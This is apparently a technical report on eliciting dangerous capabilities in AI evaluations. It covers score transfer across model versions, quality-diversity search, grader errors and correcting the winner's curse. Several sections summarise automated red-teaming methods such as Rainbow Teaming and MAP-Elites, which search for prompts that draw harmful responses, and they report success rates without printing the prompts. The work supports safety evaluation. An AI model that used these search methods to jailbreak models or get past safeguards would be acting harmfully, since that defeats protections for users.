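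An evaluator who tested every configuration on the old model may not need the old surrogates. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) replaced the surrogates' predictions with the actual old scores, and average regret fell slightly, from 10.6 to 10.0. These experiments all tuned machine-learning systems, so they do not establish how well RGPE would work on agent scaffolds.

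### When old results do harm

*Negative transfer* occurs when a search that uses old data does worse than one that uses only new data. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) measured it on a reinforcement-learning problem. Pooling all the old data did material harm in 84 of 150 runs. A method that selected which old data to use reduced that number to 21.

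The simplest safeguard is to assume a larger drift, which gives old scores less weight. A score from two versions back should get even less weight. If each version adds an independent drift of 10 points, the variance doubles over two versions, and the score is worth about 12 runs instead of 25.

A second safeguard is to reserve part of the budget for configurations the evaluator would not choose based on the old scores. Suppose the evaluator keeps the 16 old configurations with the best scores, and 4 of the other 48 are strong on the new model. Testing 12 of the 48 at random has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. At 60 runs each, those 12 take 720 runs. Testing four configurations built specifically for the new model would take another 240, bringing the reserve to a quarter of the budget.

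The evaluator can also drop old data once it predicts badly. RGPE discards an old surrogate if its typical number of ranking mistakes exceeds the 95th percentile of the new surrogate's. Without such a rule, if there were many useless surrogates, some could get weight by luck. A random ranking of five configurations has a 1 in 120 chance of being correct, so the chance that at least one of 200 random rankings is correct is over 80%.

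Rules that automatically switch transfer off when it seems unhelpful are not fully reliable. Trinkle and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this. Like the earlier check on cheap tests, such a rule also needs scores from configurations other than those that did best on earlier models.

### Whether prompts carry over

AISI describes current elicitation methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks". Recent studies of prompts mostly agree. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimized a system prompt for each of 11 models and then swapped the prompts between models. On a test of logical inference, using another model's prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% compared with the starting prompt. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but the gains were generally smaller, and a few prompts did worse than the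 originals.

Transfer may work better from weaker models to stronger ones, which is the direction an evaluator usually needs. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that a weaker model's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%. It also cites earlier work in which prompts transferred well from small models to large ones but not from large to small. Some prompts also transfer more widely than others. Among six models in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), two produced shortened prompts that worked on all the other models, while one produced a prompt that worked on none of them.

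Few studies compare successive model versions directly. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested three pairs of older models on 195 programming tasks. The table gives the change in the number of tasks solved relative to a plain prompt, averaged over three runs.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | Mistral 7B → Mistral Large |
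|---|---|---|---|
| Two worked examples | +10% → +3% | −6% → +2% | +11% → +12% |
| "Think step by step" instruction | −1% → −2% | −3% → −1% | +10% → −4% |
| Right and wrong examples with reasoning | +8% → +9% | −5% → +6% | +7% → +12% |

A change of 3% is only two or three tasks, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The largest reversal is for step-by-step instructions in the Mistral pair, but Mistral Large is also a much bigger model. The results are still a reason to retest old prompts, which uses little of the evaluation budget, rather than assume the ranking has stayed the same.

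### Whether scaffolds carry over

Scaffolds often fit the weaknesses of a particular model. In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) automatically built scaffolds for repairing software vulnerabilities. Gemma-4-31B often repeated the same command until it ran out of steps, so its scaffold interrupted these loops. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B tended to stop too early, so its scaffold made it check its repair before finishing.

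When Lbath and colleagues moved scaffolds between models, the effects ranged from a loss of 12.2 points to a gain of 24.5. The largest gain came when Gemma-4-31B used a scaffold built for a stronger model, but it gained 32.2 points with its own scaffold. These were different models, not successive versions of one model, so the drift between versions may be smaller.

Stronger models can also make parts of a scaffold unnecessary. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four elaborate scaffolds for machine-learning engineering with a single session of a simple coding agent. With the same time and hardware, the simple agent matched or beat all four on every frontier model tested. One elaborate scaffold did better on average only with a smaller model, and that difference was uncertain.

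*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests that the parts of a scaffold that make up for a model's weaknesses will become unnecessary, while the parts that manage long contexts may last. Whether those parts last depends on how they manage context. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found that compressing the history lowered two strong models' scores by 4 to 5 points on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents write whole programs from scratch.

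### Configurations that only the new model can exploit

The main danger for a safety evaluator is that a configuration too demanding for the old model may be the best for the new one. Hu and colleagues saw this when they ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in a minimal scaffold and in OpenCode, a full coding product. On repairs to existing software, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for the oldest Qwen model to 2.7 for the newest. But on ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode, which raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1% to 52.5%.

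An evaluator who dropped OpenCode because it did not help earlier Qwen models on ProgramBench would have underestimated Qwen3.7-Max by about 9 points. This kind of error always makes a model look less capable than it is.

The bell-curve prior makes the problem worse because it assigns sudden jumps almost no probability. If a configuration passed 10% of tasks on the old model and the drift is 10 points, the prior gives it about a 1 in 30,000 chance of reaching 50% on the new one. The evaluator can allow for jumps by assuming a 10% chance that the old score is irrelevant, in which case the new pass rate might be 30%, give or take 20 points. That raises the chance of reaching 50% to about 1.6%, high enough for a search to consider the configuration if the possible harm is large.

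The reserved tests should therefore include configurations the old model could not use well, such as multi-agent scaffolds, complicated tools and very long runs, since newer models usually gain more from large token budgets. They should also include a minimal scaffold, in case the new model no longer needs the help its predecessor needed.

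## Searching for many different hazards

A search for the single best configuration can leave most other hazards almost untested. Suppose an evaluator divides hacking ability into five types of task and four sets of tools, which gives a grid of 20 cells. The usual 3,840 runs pay for 64 tests of 60 runs each. The evaluator tests one configuration in each cell, then spends the other 44 tests revising the one that scored highest. These are the best pass rates in each cell at the end:

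| Task type | No tools | Command line | Browser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 5% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Writing attack code | 10% | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| Breaking into a network | 0% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Spreading through a network | 0% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Avoiding detection | 5% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

The search ran 45 of its 64 tests in one cell, raising that cell's best score from 45% to 60%. It ran only one test in every other cell, so it could not have shown whether a few revisions would have raised the score for avoiding detection with a command line from 10% to 50%.

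### MAP-Elites

*Quality-diversity* methods look for the best result in every cell. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. For an evaluator, it would work as follows:

1. Choose a score and a few *descriptors*, the features in which the results should differ, such as task type and tool set. Divide each descriptor into categories or ranges. Each combination is one cell of the *archive*.
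2. Test some initial configurations and keep the best one in each cell, called its *elite*.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its elite.
4. Test the copy and work out which cell it belongs to.
5. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the cell's elite. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget is gone.

A new configuration competes only with the elite in its own cell. For example, an evaluator might take the configuration that passes 40% on breaking into a network and adapt it to spreading through one. If the adapted version passes 35%, it replaces the 15% elite in that cell. A search for the single best configuration would have discarded it because 35% is below 40%.

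Solutions found in one cell can also lead to better solutions in other cells. Mouret and Clune used MAP-Elites to design small neural networks that recognize patterns, with the networks' wiring cost and modularity as descriptors. Most elites were changed copies of elites from nearby cells, but their longer lines of descent often crossed distant parts of the grid. With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites beat an ordinary evolutionary search, a search that also rewarded novelty, and random sampling. It also found better single networks than the ordinary search, which aimed only to find the best one. Mouret and Clune call these results preliminary. They also cite an experiment in which separate searches for each cell did worse than MAP-Elites.

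The main drawback is cost. Mouret (2018) acknowledges in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. The language-model studies below used 20 or more attempts per cell. For the 20-cell grid, 20 tests per cell at 60 runs each would take 24,000 runs, or about $38,000 at $1.60 a run.

MAP-Elites is most useful when the searcher cannot tell in advance which cell a new design will fall into. Here the evaluator chooses the task type and tools, so they can test any cell directly. The remaining advantage is that a good idea from one cell can improve designs in another.

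### Coverage and QD-score

*Coverage* is the share of cells that contain a result. The *QD-score* is the sum of the elites' scores across all filled cells, so it increases with both breadth and quality (*DEI*, 2026).

The grid above has 100% coverage because the evaluator tested something in every cell, and its QD-score is 2.95. If the evaluator had instead spread the 44 extra tests across the grid, reaching only 50% in the strongest cell but adding an average of 10 percentage points in 15 others, the QD-score would have been 4.35.

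Neither number measures danger by itself. A grid with 15% in every cell has a QD-score of 3.0, slightly more than the grid that contains a 60% result. Reporting the highest score and the number of cells above a meaningful threshold also helps. In the original grid, only 7 of the 20 cells reach 20%.

### Tests on language models

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) first applied quality-diversity search to prompts that make a model respond harmfully. Its archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. In each of 2,000 iterations, a language model rewrote a stored prompt to fit another cell, and a judge model decided whether the new prompt drew a more harmful response than the one already stored there. At the end, about 92% of the stored prompts worked on two Llama models and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all of which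 are now old.

Sharing between cells helped. On one Llama model, the method beat both a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that revised prompts only within their own cells. In a separate search for trivia questions that a model answered wrongly, it covered 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when it wrote each question from scratch.

*RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell instead of one. It collected 10,418 different prompts for one model, while the original method collected 100, the most its cells could hold. The larger set is useful for training safeguards, but because of that limit, the comparison does not show that the new prompts revealed more kinds of failure.

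In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on a grid of 625 cells defined by two features of a prompt's wording. Every method had 15,000 queries. Two judge models scored each response for harm from 0 to 1, and the team counted a cell as harmful if its score was above 0.5. PAIR refines prompts repeatedly, and TAP searches a tree of possible revisions. Each entry gives coverage, then the number of harmful cells.

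| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63%, 370 cells | 36%, 146 cells | 72%, 0 cells |
| PAIR | 61%, 291 cells | 63%, 73 cells | 59%, 0 cells |
| TAP | 42%, 255 cells | 26%, 68 cells | 30%, 0 cells |
| Random prompts | 5%, 30 cells | 1%, 3 cells | 9%, 0 cells |

MAP-Elites found the largest number of harmful cells on the two models that had any. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR covered far more of the grid than MAP-Elites but found half as many harmful cells. Under MAP-Elites, GPT-5 mini had the highest coverage of the three models and a higher QD-score than GPT-OSS-20B (213 against 166), but none of its cells counted as harmful. The comparison between methods somewhat favored MAP-Elites, because half of its rewrites were designed to move a prompt along one of the two descriptors used to measure coverage.

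These studies looked for safeguard failures in single responses. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) tested a related idea on agents, branching off from earlier conversations with deliberately different user replies. This exposed failures in more tasks than the same number of ordinary runs, but restarting the conversations more often gave diminishing returns. The study measured agents' mistakes, so it offers only indirect evidence about finding dangerous abilities.

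### Letting a model propose the categories

A fixed grid can only contain hazards that fit its categories. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) instead uses a "scientist" model to propose new kinds of task for the model under test. The scientist model is given a sample of earlier tasks, writes a new task with a way of scoring it, and discards the new task if it is too similar to its nearest neighbors in the archive. Both successes and failures stay in the archive.

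When GPT-4o proposed tasks for itself, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at about $0.10 per task. People judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, including many unusual tasks that GPT-4o had not proposed. An evaluator should therefore use more than one model to propose tasks.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) uses a surrogate model, a Gaussian process, to decide which capability to test next. A language model divided mathematics into 78 capabilities and wrote about 109 tasks for each. The Gaussian process then predicted the scores of untested capabilities from those with similar descriptions. In the main experiment, two rules for choosing the next capability reduced prediction error about equally, but neither was compared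 with random choice. The predictions rely on related capabilities having similar scores, so the method could miss a dangerous capability if the tested model scores poorly on related ones.

### Cheaper ways to spread the budget

The simplest alternative is a *stratified* budget, which gives each cell a fixed share. With 3,840 runs, each of the 20 cells gets 192, enough to test three configurations on 64 tasks each. At a pass rate of 30%, each configuration's score has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The evaluator can give more runs to cells where a hazard would be more serious.

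The evaluator can also run one bandit per hazard class. Each of the five task types gets 768 runs, and successive halving chooses among 16 configurations in four rounds of 192 runs. This produces five winners instead of one. The evaluator can add the winner from each finished search to the candidates for the next, so that a configuration that worked for one class is tested on another.

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know which hazards are serious enough to require action. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) studies how to use a fixed budget to find every arm whose mean is above a threshold. With threshold τ and margin ε, the answer must include every arm with a mean of at least τ + ε and exclude every arm with a mean below τ − ε. Arms between those values may be included or excluded.

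A simple rule for this problem is to run the arm with the lowest value of

√n × (|observed pass rate − τ| + ε),

where n is its number of runs so far. Suppose the threshold is 30% and the margin is 5 points. A configuration at 60% after 60 runs has a value of 2.7, one at 33% after 60 runs has 0.62, and one at 15% after 20 runs has 0.89. The second goes next because it is the hardest to classify. A search for the best configuration would have spent those runs on the first, which is already clearly above the threshold.

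Locatelli and colleagues maximize the chance of classifying every arm correctly. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead minimizes the expected number of misclassified arms, which suits an evaluator who can tolerate one error among 20 cells. *LinearAPT* (2024) extends the problem to arms described by features, so results from one arm can help classify others. All three methods start with a fixed list of arms, so someone still has to create good configurations for each cell.

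Bayesian optimization can also include diversity. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) subtracts a penalty for overlap in wording with the successful prompts found so far:

value = harm score − λ × similarity.

If λ is 0.5, a prompt with a predicted score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 is worth 0.35. A prompt with a predicted score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2 is worth 0.5, so it goes first. The penalty discourages near-copies, but two differently worded prompts can still exploit the same weakness.

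*BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search* (Kent, Gaier and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that combines Bayesian optimization with an archive. To rate a candidate, the method multiplies the chance that it will land in each cell of the archive by its expected improvement over that cell's elite, then adds up the results. The method treats an empty cell as having an elite with a score of zero.

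Suppose a candidate has a predicted score of 35%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It has a 70% chance of landing in a cell whose elite scores 40% and a 30% chance of landing in an empty one. Its expected improvement is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 35 ≈ 11.9 points, of which 10.5 come from the empty cell. Kent and colleagues report that BOP-Elites significantly outperformed rival methods on benchmark problems with at most 1,250 evaluations. BOP-Elites assumes exact scores, so an evaluator would have to adapt it for noisy pass rates.

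Mouret and Clune gave every method the same number of evaluations, as did Munshi and colleagues, and the agent study compared equal numbers of conversations. *DEI* held the total number of model calls constant when comparing one search with four parallel ones. The *RainbowPlus* comparison with its main rival was less even, since one took 1.45 hours and the other 13.5. None of these comparisons on language models included a stratified budget, a separate bandit for each class or a thresholding method, so it is unclear whether MAP-Elites would find more hazards than these simpler methods on the same budget. With only 64 tests for 20 cells, a stratified budget is probably the safer choice.

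### Someone has to choose the descriptors

The hazards an archive covers depend on its descriptors. An archive organized by task type and tool set can be full and still contain no example of a model misleading its users, because neither descriptor concerns deception. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that reducing behavior to two dimensions loses information.

Even a sensible grid can fill up with near-identical prompts. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed a filter that rejected rewrites too similar to the original, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells. Overlap between the stored prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

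The problem remains when automatic grouping replaces the grid, because the searcher still has to define similarity. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared two measures of similarity and two ways of grouping prompts, running ten searches of 2,000 evaluations for each combination. Under one grouping method, both measures led to the same median score among the top prompts, but one kept strong prompts spread across the starting topics while the other concentrated them in variants of a few topics. The top prompts became more alike over time in every combination. Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of groups does not by itself show that the prompts are diverse.

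An evaluator can partly allow for this by sorting the same results with a second set of descriptors that the search did not use. If an archive covers 90% of the first grid but only 20% of the second, the search was less varied than it seemed.

### How grading errors fill the archive

Each cell keeps its highest score, so one false success can fill a cell and stay there. Suppose the model has none of the 20 hazards, but an automatic grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless results as successes. After 100 attempts in each cell, the chance that a given cell has at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so about 13 of the 20 cells would appear to contain a hazard.

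Samvelyan and colleagues saw errors of this kind in a search for prompts that elicited help with cyberattacks. The automatic grader counted every cell as a success for all four models tested, but human experts agreed on only 80% to 94% of them. In another of the team's tests, on 100 specific harmful behaviors, the result depended on the classifier: one counted successful prompts for 41 behaviors and a stricter one for only 7. In the capability discovery study, the judge wrongly passed more answers than it wrongly failed, and its grades matched human grades least on the hardest tasks.

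Checking the archive for these errors takes fairly little work, because a reviewer only has to read one transcript per cell. But if that transcript is a false success, the cell may have discarded a real success with a lower score. Keeping several results in each cell, as *RainbowPlus* does, gives the reviewer other transcripts to check.

Graders can also miss hazards. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their judges with a standard toxicity classifier, the number of harmful cells on Llama 3 8B fell from 370 to 288, partly because the classifier missed harmful content in neutral or technical language. GPT-5 mini's highest score was exactly 0.50 under every method, so the way the team combined the judges' scores may have contributed to this apparent ceiling.

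### What an empty cell means

Mouret and Clune explain that a cell can stay empty because nothing belongs there or because the search missed what does. It is hard to tell from the results which is the case. Kent and colleagues had to modify BOP-Elites because it kept testing points next to cells that were impossible to reach.

Repeating a search gives some idea of how much it misses. Munshi and colleagues searched Mistral Large 3 three times, using 3,000 queries each time. Coverage averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Another search would probably have filled many of the cells that one search left empty. In the capability discovery study, about 20% of proposals were still new after 5,000 attempts, so the search was far from complete.

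A model's resistance to attacks from earlier searches is also weak evidence that it will resist attacks from a new search. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse prompts from 12 of their archives, and the success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. They then reran the whole search on the retrained model and found prompts that worked in 39% of the cells.

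## Reporting a score that was found by searching

A search for the best configuration and an archive of elites both keep the highest scores they find. Those scores are partly due to luck, so a winning score usually overstates how well the configuration will do on new tasks. This upward bias is called the *winner's curse*.

### Sixty-four equal configurations

Suppose all 64 configurations in the running example truly pass 30% of tasks, and each gets 60 independent runs. The standard error of each measured pass rate is 5.9 points. The scores differ only by chance, yet the highest will be about 44%.

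To derive that figure, treat each observed score as the true rate plus an error drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The winner is the configuration with the largest error. Let κ be the expected value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard bell curve:

κ = ∫ z × K × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(K−1) dz.

The factor K × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(K−1) is the probability density that one draw lands at z and the other K − 1 fall below it. For K = 64, κ is 2.34, so the expected winning score is 30% + 2.34 × 5.9 points ≈ 44%.

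The table gives the bias in percentage points when every configuration truly passes 30%.

| Configurations | 60 runs each | 240 runs each | 400 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| 256 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 6.5 |

Real configurations differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the genuine share of a lead averages s²/(s² + τ²), and

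bias = κ × τ²/√(s² + τ²).

Hu and Tang (2026) derive a version of this formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. With s = 6 points, the winner in the running example scores about 50% and has a true rate of about 40%, so the bias is 10 points instead of 14. With s = 12 points, the bias is 6 points.

Running every configuration on the same tasks also reduces the bias, because an easy set of tasks raises all the scores together and does not affect which configuration wins. If the errors of 64 equal configurations have a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls from 14 points to 10. The shared error stays in the reported score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

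### How much inflation researchers have found

Automated elicitation often runs as a loop in which a model repeatedly proposes a change to its own instructions, tests it on a small set of tasks and keeps it if the score improves. Hu and Tang ran such loops with small Qwen models on question classification, banking queries and school mathematics, and measured the results on 600 held-out items. In their preregistered runs, the final score on the selection tasks exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

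They found the same problem in the scores that GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, relies on to choose prompts. These are the gains with 16 selection tasks:

| Task | Gain on the selection tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Question classification | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking queries | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 selection tasks, the two gains differed by at most 3 points.

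Keeping only apparent improvements makes the bias worse when most changes do harm. Suppose a change truly lowers the score by 6 points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 6 points. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured difference will be about 9 points too high on average. In Hu and Tang's loops, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first one helped. Requiring each winner to also succeed on a second set of tasks did not improve the final held-out results, so an evaluator should not expect a stricter acceptance rule to fix the search.

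Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied prompts for 11 open models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They compared the winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it with a common reference. On mathematics questions, the winning score exceeded the reference by an average of 3.06 points after random search and 1.43 after DSPy, a prompt-optimization program. On law questions, the gaps were 1.90 and 1.01 points.

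Part of each gap is the best prompt's real advantage, not error. The reference is the expected score of a rule that picks a prompt from the shortlist at random, favoring better prompts only slightly. Under the study's settings, a prompt that scores 40% is just 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. When the team judged each reporting method against its own target, the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high. However, that comparison treated the observed scores as the true ones, so it could not detect luck already in them.

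The team's simulation measures the bias more cleanly because it used equally good options with known true scores. On 500 tasks, increasing the number of options from one to 50 raised the bias from about zero to 4.29 points. The usual 95% confidence interval around the winner's score contained the true score only 49.3% of the time.

Luck also tends to inflate the winning score on a public leaderboard. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this inflation with a *bootstrap*, which draws random samples of tasks from the benchmark. For each sample, they rank the entries again and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds that entry's score on the whole benchmark. They then average these differences and rescale them, because each sample contains fewer tasks than the benchmark.

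On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark with 500 tasks and 173 entries, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which was inflated by an estimated 0.90 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those advances were smaller than 0.90 points. The estimate comes from a snapshot taken in February 2026, so it applies only roughly to earlier leaders. On two benchmarks with 50 tasks each, the leaders' scores were inflated by an estimated 3.1 and 3.9 points.

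Outsiders cannot fully correct a reported score if the developer does not disclose how many variants it tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before a release. They calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested without invalidating its published lead. Variants that make similar errors inflate the maximum score less, so the lead required for 27 of them may be only as large as for 5 to 19 independent variants.

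Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighboring entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Chance could explain 391 of them even without hidden selection. When they assumed 27 hidden variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, their main method supported none of the other three leads, although a cruder correction supported one.

Models can give similar answers and still get different scores. Five fine-tuned versions of one small model had a typical correlation of about 0.90 across all questions, but only 0.46 in the average of their scores on two benchmarks. The smaller benchmark had 9% of the questions but contributed 91% of the noise in that average. An evaluator who averages the score on a large benchmark with the score on a few dozen hazardous tasks would have the same problem.

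### Why dropped configurations look worse than they are

Adaptive search also biases the scores of the configurations it drops. Suppose successive halving starts by giving 19 tasks to each of the 64 equal configurations, whose true rate is 30%. The 32 it drops will average about 22%, and they get no more runs to correct this. The 32 survivors will average about 38% on the same tasks. After 19 more tasks at their true rate, their average will fall to about 34%. Averaged over all 64, the scores are now about 2 points too low.

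*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) shows this asymmetry, in which the average scores of lucky options return toward their true means while those of unlucky options stay low. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) adds that choosing an option, or stopping the search, because of a high score biases the result upward. The net bias for the chosen option can therefore be positive or negative.

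The two biases together exaggerate the gain from elicitation if the evaluator compares a lucky winner with a starting configuration that the search dropped early. The evaluator can make the comparison fair by running both on the same new tasks. When Hu and Tang did this with 64 unused tasks, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7.

### Held-out tasks

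The most dependable correction is to measure the winner on tasks that played no part in the search:

1. Before the search, choose some tasks at random and set them aside.
2. Search on the other tasks, including any reading of transcripts and fixing of prompts.
3. Freeze one configuration.
4. Run it on the held-out tasks and report that score with its confidence interval.

With 400 tasks, the evaluator could hold out 100 for a final test of the winner. That test would take 100 runs, less than 3% of the 3,840-run budget. If the winner passed 40 of the held-out tasks, the 95% interval for its pass rate would be about 30% to 50%.

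The score is unbiased only if the evaluator uses the 100 held-out tasks once. Testing three equally good finalists on them and reporting the best score would bring back about 4 points of inflation. Revising the configuration after seeing the result would make the held-out tasks part of the search.

This correction has larger drawbacks when there are few tasks. If an evaluator has 40 hazardous tasks, holds out 20, and the winner passes 8 of those, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 64%. The search also gets worse because it has only 20 tasks for comparing configurations. With 64 configurations, one run per task and a true spread of 6 points, the winner's expected true rate falls from about 39% to 37%. Running each held-out task many times averages out the luck of individual runs but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks.

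The evaluator could instead search on similar, less sensitive tasks and keep all 40 hazardous tasks for the final test. With 16 passes, the interval would narrow to about 25% to 57%, but the search would depend on the substitute tasks ranking configurations correctly.

If the claim concerns only those 40 tasks, new runs of the frozen configuration on the same tasks are enough. Those runs would not support a claim about other tasks, especially if someone wrote the prompt after reading failures on these 40.

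### Repeated splits

SIREN, the reporting method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, makes a single set of evaluation tasks serve for both selection and measurement. After the search has produced a shortlist, it works as follows:

1. Split a separate set of evaluation tasks randomly into two halves.
2. Score the shortlisted configurations on the first half and turn the scores into weights.
3. Take the weighted average of their scores on the second half.
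4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the study, and average the results.
5. Calculate a confidence interval that allows for noise in both the weights and the final scores.

An evaluator interested in the most capable configuration should not use the study's nearly equal weights, which come from setting a parameter called the temperature to 1. If one configuration scores 40% and another scores 30%, lowering the temperature to 0.05 would give the first about 88% of the weight. Giving all the weight to the top scorer makes the intervals less reliable. In simulations with near-ties, those intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 94% to 96% for smoother weights.

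The extra runs are a minor drawback, since testing eight configurations on 20 evaluation tasks takes 160 runs. But each split selects on ten tasks and measures on the other ten, and more splits can't make 20 tasks represent a wider range. The theory behind SIREN's intervals also assumes many tasks. SIREN's result describes the procedure for choosing among the shortlist, so a claim about one named configuration still needs that configuration's own held-out score.

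### Shrinkage

*Shrinkage* pulls each score toward the average, and pulls harder when the scores are noisy. It needs no extra tasks or runs:

corrected score = average + (observed score − average) × s²/(s² + τ²).

The evaluator estimates s² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores. In the running example, with an average of 30%, a true spread of 6 points and a standard error of 5.9 points, the multiplier is 0.51, so a winning score of 50% shrinks to about 40%.

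Shrinkage also lowers the estimate for a configuration that really is much better. If a new tool raises one configuration's true score to 60% and it scores 60%, the formula gives an estimate of 45%. With only 40 tasks, the multiplier would fall to 0.41 and the estimate to about 42%, and the evaluator's estimate of s² would be less certain. Shrinkage is therefore useful for choosing which configurations to test again, but risky as the final estimate of a dangerous capability.

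Xu and colleagues compared several corrections in a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, with 472 tasks and 173 entries. The repeated splits in this simulation estimate how much the leader's score drops on unused tasks, so they differ from SIREN's. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error, and both columns are in percentage points.

| Correction to the leader's score | Average bias left | Typical error |
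|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage probably removed little of the bias because scores varied much more across the whole leaderboard than among the entries near the top. Even the best corrections left a typical error of about 1.5 points, because removing the average bias does not remove the chance error in a particular score.

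Scores on small benchmarks are harder to correct. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, the team used half the tasks to select a leader and the other half to check its score. The leader's score was 7.8 points too high on average, and the bootstrap removed only 4.6 of those points.

### Inference conditional on selection

Another approach uses all the data and finds the true rates that could plausibly have produced the winner's score, given that it won. If two configurations have independent errors, the winner's score follows a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score, because a lower score would not have won.

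Suppose the winner scores 45% with a standard error of 5.9 points. If the runner-up scores 30%, the correction barely changes the 95% interval, which is about 32% to 57% with it and 33% to 57% without it. If the runner-up scores 44%, the conditional estimate falls to about 22% and the lower limit falls below zero. Under this method, such a narrow win gives almost no information about the winner's true rate. With a few dozen tasks, standard errors are larger and most wins are narrow in this sense.

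The method also has to match the selection rule. *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) explains that conditional methods need a separate derivation for each selection procedure. Such a derivation is manageable for "choose the highest score", but not for a search where an engineer reads transcripts and invents new prompts.

*Data thinning* avoids those derivations by splitting the information in a measurement into two independent parts, one for choosing and one for estimating. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) notes that this can work even with a single measurement per option, where there are no separate observations to divide. The noise must follow a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve with a known variance. An evaluator who has task-level results can usually hold out tasks instead.

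### Two errors that do not cancel

Selection inflates the chosen configuration's score, while incomplete search understates what the model can do. In symbols, the reported score minus the best that a realistic misuser could achieve is

(reported score − f(x̂)) − (misuser's best − f(x̂)),

where f(x̂) is the true rate of the chosen configuration. Suppose the winner scores 50% in the search, its true rate is 40%, and a misuser could reach 55%. The inflation is 10 points and the search missed 15, so the reported score is 5 points too low. If the misuser could reach only 44%, it would be 6 points too high.

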